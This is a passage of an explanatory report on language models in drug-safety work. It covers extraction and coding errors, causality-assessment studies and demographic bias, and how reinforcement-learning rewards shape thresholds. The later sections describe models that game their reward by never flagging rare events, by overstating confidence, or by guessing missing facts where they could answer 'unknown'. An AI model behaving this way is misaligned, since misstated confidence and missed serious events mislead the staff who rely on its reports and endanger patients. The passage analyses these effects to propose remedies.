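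*Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events* describes a broader test by Dai and colleagues on medical records, scientific literature and social media. With five examples in the prompt, GPT-4 recognised drug names with an F1 of about 92%, but its F1 for adverse events was between about 52% and 69%, depending on the type of text. Drug names are distinctive words, while the same reaction can appear as "vertigo", "dizzy spells" or "the room was spinning".

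*Application of Language Models for the Analysis of Adverse Drug Events* (Schreier, Yazdani and colleagues, 2026), a scoping review that maps research in the field, found 49 relevant studies published between January 2015 and October 2025. Thirty-three were about detecting adverse events in text after a drug's approval, and the rest were about predicting harms before approval. Of the 49 studies, 38 used public data. Twenty-eight used English data, two French, two Swedish, one Korean and one Chinese. Most relied on BERT and other older models that classify text, and only six used GPT models.

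Schreier and colleagues found little external validation, meaning tests on data from outside the setting where a system was developed, and none of the studies of marketed drugs had checked its results against established evidence. Some, for example, had extracted side effects from social media without comparing them with those that later clinical trials confirmed. A model can extract patients' complaints accurately and still add only noise to a search for safety signals. According to the review, researchers also rarely checked whether a model's probabilities were accurate, although the cost-based threshold for opening a message depends on that accuracy.

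A company that processes Finnish emails about a new migraine drug therefore has almost no published evidence that matches its case. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a 2026 systematic review, similarly concludes that much of the work in the field consists of proofs of concept that depend on benchmarks and are only partly connected to real use. It also found that models were more reproducible when extracting or classifying information than when interpreting it.

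### Six kinds of extraction error

The examples below are invented, but the studies describe most of these errors.

| Error | Text | What the model records |
|---|---|---|
| Missed event | "She has a rash, and her liver enzymes have tripled." | Rash |
| Invented event | "Stopped Velmarin today to protect his kidneys." | Kidney injury |
| Negation | "No jaundice since she started Velmarin." | Jaundice |
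| History mistaken for a reaction | "An antibiotic gave her hepatitis in 2019. Velmarin started today." | Hepatitis from Velmarin |
| Wrong drug blamed | "On Velmarin since May. Hives an hour after his first amoxicillin." | Hives from Velmarin |
| Wrong MedDRA term | "I nearly fainted." | Syncope (fainting) instead of presyncope |

In 376 of the Chinese notes, DeepSeek-V3 found the right sentence but got the details wrong. The main problem was omitted reactions, which accounted for about 41% of the discrepancies. Some of these omissions were clinically important, such as a low platelet count. Missed events were also the most common error in the European label dataset.

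Ma and colleagues examined 15 notes that all three of their models got wrong. In 12 of them, the models reported an event that the reference standard did not accept. Five of the 12 involved precautions, such as stopping an antibiotic to avoid kidney damage or warning a family about possible side effects, and three involved reactions to blood transfusions. Clear instructions can prevent many errors of this type. DeepSeek-V3 wrongly flagged 4.0% of the event-free notes in an uncurated set, and adding rules to the prompt cut this to 1.6%.

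Models can also make up information that has no basis in the text. Ma and colleagues cite a study in which up to 42% of visit summaries written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 contained fabrications. Writing a summary gives a model more freedom than filling in a field, so the rate for extraction may be lower. Because of this risk, Hakim, Painter and colleagues developed automatic checks, described in *The need for guardrails with large language models in pharmacovigilance* (2025).

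Some of the 12 "invented" events might be correct by a safety department's standards. In one note, a patient on insulin had low blood sugar and the doctor reduced the dose. The pharmacists saw too little evidence that insulin was the cause, but a company that received this account would probably treat it as a suspected reaction. The three events that every model missed are more worrying. In all three, the doctor only suspected a drug, writing for instance that a metabolic disturbance was "suspected diuretic-related". Pharmacovigilance depends on such tentative remarks because the people who first report a new harm are rarely certain of its cause. Ma and colleagues report that retrieved examples could correct these failures, but a company should confirm this on its own reports of uncertain cases.

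Ma and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3 with retrieval on 100 difficult notes, which included negations, abbreviations, and statements about timing and cause. It reached 94% recall and 92% precision on the whole set, but they did not measure negation separately. Machine translation can also remove negations before extraction begins. CIOMS describes a translation tool that a company assessed with BLEU, which scores how closely the wording resembles that of human translations. A translation that turned "no jaundice" into "jaundice" would lose only one word and could still score well. In that project, a human translator checked every text.

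Several studies report that models confuse past and present, but don't give a rate. The May 2026 preprint reports that models mistook existing allergies for new reactions and sometimes recorded an illness as a side effect of the drug prescribed for it. The check of European reports in an earlier section showed that people make the second mistake too. For Velmarin, a migraine drug, this would mean recording migraine as a reaction to the tablet. The analyst could then not distinguish these entries from those of patients whose headaches the tablet had made worse.

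To attribute an adverse event to the right drug, a model has to connect statements that may be several lines apart. Dietrich and Hollstein (2025), in *Performance and Reproducibility of Large Language Models in Named Entity Recognition*, found that GPT-4 without any examples was about as good at recognising individual medical terms as T5, a much smaller model that they had fine-tuned. The fine-tuned T5 was significantly better at recognising combinations of product and event. An older or smaller model can therefore be the better choice for a narrow task if the company has enough labelled cases to train it.

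### Coding into MedDRA

Coding errors can occur even when extraction is perfect. *Development of a European Union Time-Indexed Reference Dataset* first searched MedDRA for an exact match to each extracted term, which worked for 73.5% of terms. For each remaining term, DeepSeek-V3 predicted the term's organ classes and then chose the best match within them, which matched a further 22.2%. The total of 95.7% is the share of terms for which the program found a MedDRA entry, including near matches.

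The coding program also had a flaw unrelated to the language model. Many MedDRA terms belong to more than one organ class, one of which is officially primary. The program kept whichever class it had loaded last, so it could file a reaction under a secondary class. Counts of reactions by organ class would then be wrong, even if every individual term was right. Testing the language model alone would not have revealed this, which is a good reason to test the complete system.

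*A framework for structuring Thai medical documents*, published in October 2026, shows more clearly how much accuracy can fall when models must code terms as well as extract them. It covered general medical terms and used SNOMED CT, another large medical dictionary. When models only had to extract the exact term, precision was 76% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. When the first code they proposed also had to be right, precision fell to 47% and 41%. The results do not transfer directly to MedDRA or to adverse events, but a supplier's extraction score clearly does not show how good its coding is.

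### The same text, a different answer

Dietrich and Hollstein also tested repeatability, which companies need to keep a validated system under control. Neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4 gave reliably repeatable output. OpenAI had by then introduced features to make outputs more consistent, including a system fingerprint, which identifies the configuration that produced an answer. *A review for navigating the trade-offs* notes that answers with the same fingerprint could still differ.

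The two researchers recommended using GPT models to propose labels for training data. People can correct these labels before using them to train a smaller model, which can then run on the company's own computers, where no supplier can change it. Their results do not show that variation is always harmful. A date written as "1 June" in one run and "01/06" in another causes little trouble, but if a liver failure appears in only four of five runs, the patient's case can lose its priority.

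### Superseded models

Almost all of these results come from models that their makers have since replaced. The CIOMS trial used GPT-4, and the clinical note studies used GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and older or smaller models. The newest models named in any of the studies are Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, both from 2025, which the Thai study used. The models available in December 2026 are considerably more capable, so an F1 of 0.524 for linking drugs to events does not show the limit of what language models can do.

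It is just as risky to assume that a better model resolves the problems in these studies. A test with 25 positive articles is still small, and the fatal cases that a sampling method left out are still missing. A high score on mathematics or programming also does not show that a model will report a doctor's hesitant remark about a diuretic. The six kinds of error are a reasonable list of what to look for when the company runs its own test.

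### How often researchers scored rare, serious events separately

The CIOMS trial, the Chinese study, GSK's literature screening and the European label dataset all cover many kinds of adverse event, but none reports recall separately for serious events or for rare ones. Ma and colleagues limited each drug to three appearances among the notes with an event so that common drugs would not dominate the result, but a missed rash still counted as much as a missed case of liver failure. In three of the 49 studies in the scoping review, a model classified how serious an event was, but this does not measure whether it misses serious events more often than others.

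The main exceptions come from immunotherapy. *Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events* describes a hospital study by Sun and colleagues in which a language model found 94.7% of patients with severe immune reactions. A second tool from the same group screened for myocarditis, a rare and often fatal inflammation of the heart muscle. Within a day of admission, it had a recall of 95.5% and a specificity of 95.4%. If one admitted patient in 100 had myocarditis, about 17% of the tool's alerts would be correct.

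These studies show that researchers can measure recall for a rare, dangerous reaction if they set out to do so. But the developers could build a tool to look for myocarditis because doctors already knew that checkpoint inhibitors can cause it. Developers cannot name a reaction for a model to look for if nobody has identified it yet.

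## What published studies show about triage and causality judgements

After a model has found "liver failure" and "Velmarin" in the nurse's email, someone still has to judge how urgent the report is and whether the drug caused the liver failure. These judgements are harder to score than extraction. A reviewer can check an extracted event against the text, but the text often lacks the information needed to establish the cause, and experts who read the same report often disagree.

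### The WHO-UMC categories and the Naranjo scale

*Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (Mouton, Mehta and colleagues, 2017) reports that two methods of causality assessment are frequently used. In the World Health Organization-Uppsala Monitoring Centre (WHO-UMC) system, an assessor places the link between one drug and one event in one of six categories. The guidance is deliberately unspecific and leaves much to clinical judgement. The table paraphrases the categories and applies them to the nurse's patient.

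| Category | Meaning | When it would fit the nurse's patient |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing, no other explanation, recovery after stopping and, if necessary, a return of the event on re-exposure | Her liver fails again on a second course, which no doctor would risk |
| Probable | Reasonable timing, other causes unlikely, reasonable response to stopping | Normal paracetamol doses, negative hepatitis tests, recovery off Velmarin |
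| Possible | Reasonable timing, but an illness or another drug could also explain the event | The facts in the email of 1 June |
| Unlikely | Improbable timing, or another cause explains the event well | Blood tests show a paracetamol overdose |
| Conditional | A temporary category while the assessor seeks more data | The assessor is waiting for the ward to call back |
| Unassessable | Too little or contradictory information, which nobody can complete | The ward cannot trace the patient |

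On 1 June the best answer is "possible". Five weeks is a plausible interval, but the nurse did not give the paracetamol dose or say whether the patient is recovering. An assessor who has just left a message with the ward could equally defend "conditional". One phone call could move the case to "probable" or "unlikely", and a model given only the email cannot predict which.

The Naranjo scale, published in 1981, replaces overall judgement with ten questions and adds up the points.

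| Question | Yes | No | Unknown | The nurse's email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Are there earlier conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Did the event follow the drug? | +2 | −1 | 0 | +2 |
| 3. Did it improve after stopping the drug or giving an antidote? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Did it return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Could other causes alone explain it? | −1 | +2 | 0 | −1 |
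| 6. Did it return on a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7. Did tests find a toxic level of the drug? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8. Did its severity follow the dose? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9. Had the patient reacted to a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10. Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful". The email scores 1, or "possible". If the ward rules out paracetamol and hepatitis and sends the liver test results, question 5 changes from −1 to +2 and question 10 from 0 to +1, which raises the total to 5, or "probable". Three of the four added points come from question 5, on alternative causes, which language models often answer differently from experts.

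The scale also favours known reactions. Reports rarely contain answers to questions 6 to 9. Without them, a previously undescribed reaction can score at most 8, even if it returned on re-exposure, so it cannot be rated "definite".

### How far experts agree with each other

Mouton and colleagues had four experienced assessors rate 48 drug-event pairs from South African hospitals, with two of them applying the WHO-UMC system to each pair. The two chose the same category for 34 pairs (71%), and the overall kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61. One assessor tended to choose "probable", another "possible" and a third "unlikely", so a model's score would depend partly on whose ratings it was compared with.

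Agreement between assessors on causality can be low. *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment* reports a kappa of 0.45 for seven assessors who applied the Naranjo scale to 40 cases. Agreement was even lower in a 2007 study, where five senior experts independently judged 31 drug-event pairs and had a kappa of 0.05, barely better than chance, as Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance*.

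Missing facts can also make agreement look better than it is. Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues had assessors apply the Naranjo scale to 723 FAERS reports. For 99% of the reports, the assessors scored 0 on whether the event followed the drug, because the treatment dates were missing. They scored 0 on questions 7, 8 and 9 for every report. A program that always wrote 0 for those three questions would agree with the assessors perfectly without evaluating the reports.

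### GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 on the WHO-UMC system

*Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with three experts on 337 drug-event pairs from 55 FAERS reports. The experts missed their agreement target in a first practice round, discussed the criteria, and reached a kappa of 0.76 on the final set. Their majority vote was the reference standard. The models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the full and mini versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Each model rated every pair five times under each of six prompts.

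Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with a kappa of 0.64 and 80% of its ratings correct. GPT-5.4 reached 0.50 and 69% with its best prompt. These accuracies are less impressive than they look. The experts had rated 61% of the pairs "unlikely", so a program that always gave that answer would have scored slightly higher than the weakest of the 24 combinations of model and prompt (58%). The best combination's score is also partly due to luck, because the researchers picked that combination using the same cases they scored it on.

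Gemini 2.5 Flash's errors were concentrated in the "possible" category. It agreed with only 28% of the experts' "possible" ratings, compared with 91% of their "unlikely" ratings and 79% of their "probable" ones. It rated 41% of the "possible" pairs as "unlikely" and 32% as "probable". It also chose "certain" too often, and about three in ten of those ratings were wrong. Its 92% recall for "certain" is based on only five pairs, which the researchers added because their random sample contained none.

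Ha and colleagues conclude that the models are not suitable for deciding alone but may help with preliminary triage. They suggest that experts carefully review the pairs a model rates "possible". Reviewing only those pairs would miss some that experts consider at least "possible". The published figures imply that these make up about 11% of the pairs the best model rated "unlikely".

The test cases were also more complete and better organized than most messages a company will receive. Every drug had to have full start and end dates, and the models received lists of fields instead of free text. In a related study from the same group with very similar criteria, 5,346 reports from 2024 qualified, compared with nearly 1.5 million FAERS cases for that year.

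### What the reported improvements were measured against

The earliest of these studies used models that are now far out of date. *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models for Causality Assessment of Individual Case Safety Reports* (Abate, Poncato and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 150 American reports of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. The models had to follow a World Health Organization procedure designed for vaccines, which is different from the WHO-UMC system. In this procedure, the assessor answers a sequence of questions to reach a verdict such as "consistent with a causal association".

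Median agreement with a human expert on individual questions was 71% for GPT-3.5 and 53% for Gemini, while two human experts agreed on 94%. But GPT-3.5 completed the whole procedure correctly in only 34% of cases, and Gemini in 7%. Gemini's verdict contradicted its own answers in 47% of cases. An ordinary program can prevent this error by working out the verdict from the answers, but it can't correct a wrong answer. GPT-3.5 failed to recognise heart inflammation as a known effect of the vaccines in 7% of cases, and Gemini in 13%.

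*Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment* (Heckmann, Papoutsi and colleagues, 2026) later tested small models trained on medical text. The best model agreed with the experts' final Naranjo category in 63% of 150 reports. The researchers present this as almost double the 34% of the earlier study, although the two figures measure different things on different cases. The model's agreement fell to 23% when it followed a WHO procedure that the paper describes in much the same terms as the vaccine one. The models also tended to give confident answers where the human assessors had written "unknown".

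In their July 2026 tuning study, Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues tested whether a better temperature setting would help GPT-5.2. No single temperature was better across all the reports. But when they let a search program choose a temperature for each of 100 reports, agreement on the final category rose from 45% to 72%.

This gain is hard to use because the program guided its search by scoring the model's answers against the experts' answers to the same reports, and a new report has no expert answer. Selecting answers this way can also raise the measured accuracy without improving the model. If a model is right 45% of the time and someone who knows the answer picks the better of two independent attempts, the apparent success rate is 1 − 0.55², or about 70%. The published figures also imply that the experts rated 65 of the 100 reports "possible" and 35 "doubtful", so a program that always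 answered "possible" would have scored 65%, well above the untuned model and not far below the tuned one.

MARCA, the October 2026 system from Lopez and colleagues, divides the work among four agents, which are model-driven components with separate instructions. One summarises up to three articles, one checks the drug's label, one classifies the event as a measurable sign or a symptom only the patient can feel, and one writes an assessment of the case. For the three questions that earlier systems handled worst, a retrieval step can add similar cases that experts have already scored. MARCA's final categories agreed with the expert reference for 79% of 1,562 drug-event pairs, with a kappa of 0.59.

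That figure is for a person working with MARCA, because a junior assessor read the agents' output and set the scores. The paper mentions only one junior assessor, who also drafted the reference answers that a senior expert then reviewed, so some of the agreement may be that person agreeing with their own earlier judgements. A single report supplied 371 of the 1,562 pairs. Kappa was only 0.27 on alternative causes, the question that matters so much for the nurse's patient.

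Lopez and colleagues measured the effect of retrieval on 60 pairs, chosen because the system without retrieval disagreed with the experts on at least one of the three questions. Agreement rose from 65% to 83% on alternative causes and from 18% to 100% on objective evidence. Agreement had little room to fall in a sample selected this way, so the gain on ordinary reports is unknown. The retrieved examples also came from other reports in the evaluation set and included the same experts' scores, so a model would learn those experts' scoring conventions from them as well as any medical knowledge.

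| Study | Final agreement | Score for always giving the commonest answer | Comparison behind the reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heckmann, Papoutsi and colleagues | 63% | Not reported | An earlier study with other cases, another procedure and a stricter measure |
| Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues | 72% | 65% | The same 100 reports at temperature zero, with expert answers steering the search |
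| Lopez and colleagues | 79% | 56% | For retrieval, 60 pairs chosen because of earlier disagreement |
| Ha and colleagues | 80% | 61% | A plain prompt on the same reports, with no clear difference |

To limit costs, MARCA also cut each case description to 1,400 characters before passing it to the models. In a long hospital letter, a relevant drug such as paracetamol might well appear after that point, and MARCA's agreement score would not reveal the omission.

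### Seriousness, validity and urgency

A model's agreement with human assessors on causality is poor evidence that it can set priorities. Regulators assume that anyone who volunteers a report suspects the drug, so the company must still send them the nurse's case within 15 days even if a model rates the link "unlikely". A causality rating can help assessors decide what to read first, but it cannot replace the seriousness flag.

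There is little direct evidence on how well models flag serious reports. Only three of the 49 studies that Schreier and colleagues reviewed had a model classify seriousness. The closest test of validity checks is the literature screening by Glaser and colleagues, which included 25 reportable articles. European regulators list the triage of serious reports as an emerging use, which indicates interest but doesn't show how well models perform. None of these sources provides a miss rate for serious reports that a company could use for planning.

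None of the causality studies reports errors on serious reports separately. Their published figures can be used to count a related error, in which the system chose "unlikely" or "doubtful" when experts saw at least a possible link. Where experts saw such a link, Gemini 2.5 Flash made this error in about 17% of ratings in the study by Ha and colleagues, and the MARCA workflow made it in 28% of pairs. The study by Abate and colleagues had the most clearly serious cases, since 68% of the patients needed hospital treatment. In 65 of its 150 reports, Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the timing consistent with the vaccine as the cause but then gave a weaker verdict than the procedure required.

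Such an error would delay the review of a report at a company that reads the highest-rated cases first. This delay matters most for new harms. According to Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Clinical assessment*, identifying a signal typically takes more than one case report, and the centre's assessors then judge the series as a whole. The early reports in such a series may each be only "possible", the category that the best model in the Ha study recognised least often.

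### Whether irrelevant patient details change the answer

A triage model should give the same answer whether a patient owns or rents her home. Liu, Zhang and Bala (2025), in *Robust or Suggestible?*, tested this with GPT-4o and a small medical version of Meta's Llama 3. They took 1,000 FAERS records of cancer patients and asked the models whether the reported adverse event would happen, given the patient's age, sex, weight, disease and drug. They then added one of 25 social descriptions, such as "a homeowner", and told the models to act as a general practitioner, a specialist or a patient.

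In the specialist role, the Llama model answered "yes" for 78% of patients described as having less than a high school education and for 44% of the same patients described as having a postgraduate degree. In the general practitioner role, GPT-4o answered "yes" for 76% of patients described as homeless and 52% of those described as homeowners. The 95% confidence intervals extend only about three percentage points either way, so chance does not explain these gaps. Some of the models' explanations were absurd, such as one attributing hair loss during chemotherapy to being a high school graduate.

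Liu and colleagues present the results as accuracy, but all 1,000 events had been reported, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. The higher accuracy for homeless patients therefore means only that the models predicted harm more often for them.

The prompt also limits what the study can show, because it stated that the answer without any social detail was "yes", then told the model to incorporate the detail and re-evaluate. A model that changed its answer was partly following that instruction. Homelessness can also affect how people store and take medicines, although the researchers call the social details clinically irrelevant. The experiment shows that a prompt can easily push these models into using social details, but not how often they would do so unprompted when reading a side-effect report.

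A company can test this by adding a sentence such as "she rents her flat" to copies of several hundred serious reports and running both versions with its normal prompt. Because flags can also change between identical runs, it should compare the number of changed flags with the number that change when it runs the unaltered reports twice.

### Whether agreement with experts shows correctness

The best argument for using experts as the standard is that there is no better standard for a single case. Nobody can observe what would have happened to the nurse's patient without Velmarin. Assessors know about drugs, diseases and hospital practice, and when three of them independently reach the same conclusion, a model that disagrees is more likely to be wrong than they are. Companies and regulators already act on such judgements. If a model agreed with a panel as well as another qualified assessor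 does, rejecting it for lack of proof would hold it to a standard that no human assessor meets.

The best argument against relying on agreement with experts is that it can measure shared conventions instead of truth. In the tuning study, the instructions for scoring objective evidence were to assume that doctors had run suitable tests whenever the event was a medical sign, even if the report mentioned none. GPT-5.2 did not assume this in 247 of the 723 reports, and each time this counted as an error. On timing, the experts scored 0 when a report gave no dates, while the model often inferred that the event had followed the drug. This also lowered agreement, although the inference is reasonable when the drug is reported as the cause.

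Experts may also know less about a case than the person who reported it. *Expert-referenced evaluation of large language models for primary suspect drug identification* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models pick the drug most likely to have caused the event in FAERS reports. Across 45 usable cases, the experts' choices were matched by the models in 87% to 92%, by pharmacy students in 87%, and by the original FAERS labels in 78%. A choice counted as a match if it was any of the drugs the experts had named, and they had named more than one in 28 of the cases. The experts saw only coded fields, whereas the original reporter may have known the patient. The FAERS labels' lower score could therefore reflect the reporters' mistakes or the experts' lack of information.

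For established reactions, the argument for relying on expert judgement is strong enough to justify having a model draft an assessment that a physician then checks. The argument is much weaker for new reactions. Doctors once thought it implausible that cisapride could disturb the heart rhythm, and a model whose ratings always matched theirs would also have rated the first reports "unlikely".

Ha and colleagues counted 6,228 FAERS cases from 2024 in which the event came back when the patient took the drug again. A more demanding test would be to remove that fact from the reports and check whether the model still rates these drug-event pairs above otherwise similar ones. The test would be of little use for liver failure, though, because doctors rarely give a drug again after a reaction that nearly killed the patient.

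## What training on checkable answers leaves uncorrected

Some behaviors of the models in these studies, such as answering confidently where assessors wrote "unknown", may come from how developers train them. After a model has learned to predict text, developers often use verifiable-reward training, a form of reinforcement learning in which a program scores each answer against a known correct one. This method suits mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers immediately. A drug company could also use it on its own closed cases, which contain thousands of flags, dates and MedDRA terms that a program can compare with a model's output.

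### How the training works

A leading version is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, describe in these steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, choosing words partly at random.
2. A program gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
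3. The program calculates each answer's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of the group.
4. The training software makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. A cap limits how much a single update can change the model.

The advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − m) / s,

where r_i is its reward, m the group's mean reward and s the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a model reads the nurse's email about Velmarin eight times and answers "serious" twice and "non-serious" six times. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so the model becomes more likely to answer "serious" the next time it reads a similar email.

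Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce a reference answer word by word. Training with verifiable rewards lets the model reach the answer in its own way, which may help it with unfamiliar material. *Med-RLVR* (2025) reports that a small model trained this way on medical multiple-choice questions did about as well as a supervised one on familiar types of question and 8 percentage points better on unfamiliar types. In *ChestPheNoT* (2026), which studied extraction from radiology reports, adding GRPO after supervised training changed scores by less than one point on reports like those in the training data. It raised the F1 score for findings by 1.5 to 2.9 points on one set of reports from another source.

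The most direct evidence from drug safety comes from *EAGER* (Adjali, Liang and colleagues, 2026). It reports results for a model with seven billion parameters (adjustable numbers), trained on seven collections of text, including PHEE, which contains 4,827 annotated passages from medical case reports. The model's mean F1 on PHEE was 60.4%, compared with 52.6% for the best earlier method, though an appendix gives slightly different figures, with a gap of about six points. On the strictest of the six measures, which requires the right detail in the right role for the right event, it scored only 44.7%. Supervised training left the model's score at about 30%, which suggests that those settings barely trained it. The study is therefore poor evidence that reinforcement learning beats well-tuned supervised training. Its scores also do not separate serious events from mild ones.

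### A right-or-wrong reward puts the threshold at 50%

Suppose the wording of a message leaves a probability p that it describes a serious event. Over many such messages, the answer "serious" earns an average reward of p, and "non-serious" earns 1 − p. The model therefore does best by answering "serious" only when

p > 1 − p, or p > 0.5.

The cost-based threshold for the Velmarin mailbox was about 0.5%, a hundred times lower. Given 1,000 messages that each have a 10% chance of describing a serious event, a model perfectly optimized for this reward would miss all 100 serious events and still receive 90% of the possible reward. It would also give the same answer every time, so staff could not detect its uncertainty by running it repeatedly.

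*Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in a model trained to predict hospital readmission from discharge summaries. The model received a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. When the two classes were not balanced in training, it predicted readmission for 6% of patients, although the true rate was 22%. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, fell from 0.620 before reinforcement learning to 0.586. With balanced classes, it rose to 0.652 instead.

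Balancing works because it changes the threshold. If half the training messages are serious, the best policy is to flag any message whose probability of being serious exceeds the share of serious messages in the original data. The threshold falls to 1% for a mailbox where 1% of messages are serious, which is close to the cost-based figure, but only to 20% for the seriousness flag, where one report in five is serious. To reach 0.5%, serious cases would have to make up about 67% of the training data for the mailbox and 98% for the flag, which would leave the model few non-serious reports to learn from.

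A more direct remedy is to weight the reward by the consequences of an error, for example by giving 200 points for recognising a serious message and 1 point for recognising a harmless one. But in standard GRPO these weights have no effect. All answers in a group concern the same message, so the weight multiplies both the top and the bottom of the advantage formula and cancels out. If two of eight answers recognise the nurse's email and earn 200 points each, the mean is 50, the standard deviation is about 87, and their advantage is 1.73, the same as if they had earned 1 point each. For the weights to have an effect, the developer has to replace the group's standard deviation with a number that is the same for all groups, or not divide at all.

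In *MedGuardBench*, Khosravi, Wen and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using the standard deviation of the whole batch. They trained 12 models to judge whether a prescription was safe for a particular patient, with a reward that penalized missing an unsafe prescription most heavily. The cases were 5,001 invented scenarios about 87 drugs, and the test covered 11 drugs not in the training data. Ten models missed a smaller share of unsafe prescriptions than with supervised training alone, but seven raised more false alarms. The four models below show how much the results varied.

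| Model | Unsafe prescriptions missed, before and after | Safe prescriptions flagged, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 12.9% → 1.2% | 3.7% → 12.8% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 4.7% → 1.6% | 15.4% → 40.1% |
| Llama-Guard-2-8B | 3.7% → 2.4% | 17.4% → 13.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.6% → 4.5% | 24.6% → 12.9% |

Qwen3-4B missed nearly three times as many unsafe prescriptions after training with a reward meant to prevent misses. The reward also penalized false flags, among other things, and the researchers added about 1,000 difficult cases, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of penalizing misses. The researchers suspect that the penalty for false flags made the models worse at naming rare types of risk, such as those related to body weight. The test had only 12 cases of that type, but the concern is reasonable for drug safety, because a model can avoid such a penalty by never naming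 a rare event. Weighting the penalties can move a model's threshold for flagging in the right direction, but a company still has to measure the resulting threshold.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

A company can choose the threshold after training if the model learns to state a probability instead of a label. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains models to give an answer and their confidence in it. The reward combines a point for a correct answer with a Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome. On a range of question-answering tasks outside drug safety, ordinary reinforcement learning made the models' confidence less accurate, while the combined reward made it more accurate and kept the accuracy of the answers high.

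The same idea works for the seriousness of a message. If the true probability is p and the model states q, the average penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²,

which is smallest when q = p. The model therefore does best by stating what it really expects, and the company can apply its 0.5% threshold to the result.

The Brier score is least sensitive where this threshold lies. Estimating a true probability p as q adds (q − p)² to the average penalty. If a message has a 2% probability of being serious and the model estimates 0.1%, staff leave it closed when they should have opened it, yet the extra penalty is only about 0.0004. Estimating 30% when the true probability is 50% adds 0.04, about 110 times as much, although staff would open that message anyway. A logarithmic score would be better for rare events because it penalises near-certainty in a wrong answer much more heavily.

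Dividing by each group's standard deviation can also distort this reward. Higher stated probabilities earn more in groups about serious messages and less in groups about harmless ones, and the division gives each group about the same influence. Among messages with a 2% probability of being serious, the harmless ones outnumber the serious ones by 49 to 1, so training would push the stated probability towards zero.

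A reward based on a model's stated probabilities can still encourage exaggeration. *Pandemic-Potential Viruses are a Blind Spot for Frontier Open-Source LLMs* describes using GRPO to train a small model to state the probability that a patient's infection was viral. Apart from a tiny constant, the reward formula simplifies to the probability the model gave to the correct class. If the model's estimate is 70% that an infection is viral, it earns 0.58 on average by stating 70%, but 0.70 by stating 100%. The best-rewarded answer switches from 0% to 100% when the model's estimate passes 50%, the same threshold as for a right-or-wrong reward.

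### Guessing a missing fact

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Their argument is about scoring, so it also applies to training if developers use the same scoring as the reward.

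The nurse's email did not say when her patient took the first Velmarin tablet. A model that counts back five weeks from the liver failure and enters 24 April might be right one time in seven. Whether training encourages this guess depends on where the reference answer comes from. If the company trains on finished cases, the reference may contain a date that the ward gave later by telephone. The guess then scores one seventh of a point on average, and a blank scores zero. If annotators record only what the email states, the correct entry is a blank, and training can reward it like any other correct answer.

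Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested this on mathematics problems. They trained four models on about 40,000 answerable problems with PPO, an older reinforcement learning method. Afterward, the models answered "I don't know" to at most 8% of unanswerable word problems, though the instructions offered that option. The researchers then made 10% of the training problems unanswerable, for example by deleting a necessary fact, and rewarded the models for answering "I don't know" to them.

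This raised the refusal rate on the word problems to between 79% and 85% in three of the models, but to only 4% in the fourth and smallest. The effect carried over to unanswerable factual questions, where one model's refusal rate rose from 1% to 94%. Accuracy fell on some answerable problems, usually by no more than five percentage points, though it fell further on a set of just 40 problems. Faulty training examples may explain part of this loss, because about 13% of the modified problems in a manually checked sample did not meet the researchers' standard.

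A company could make similar training cases by deleting the start date, the dose or the outcome from copies of real reports and leaving the matching field blank in the reference answer. It would also need to test for the opposite error, since a model that has learned to leave fields blank may omit a date that is in the report.

Kalai and colleagues propose a different remedy for tests, which a developer could also use as a reward. The instructions state a confidence level t, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is c, answering beats a blank when

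c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) > 0, or c > t.

At a confidence threshold of 90%, a model loses nine points for a wrong answer. This rule suits judgements such as choosing a MedDRA term, but not facts the reporter never gave. A model that is 95% sure of a missing start date would still enter it, although nobody could verify the date.

### Rare events that the model never gets right

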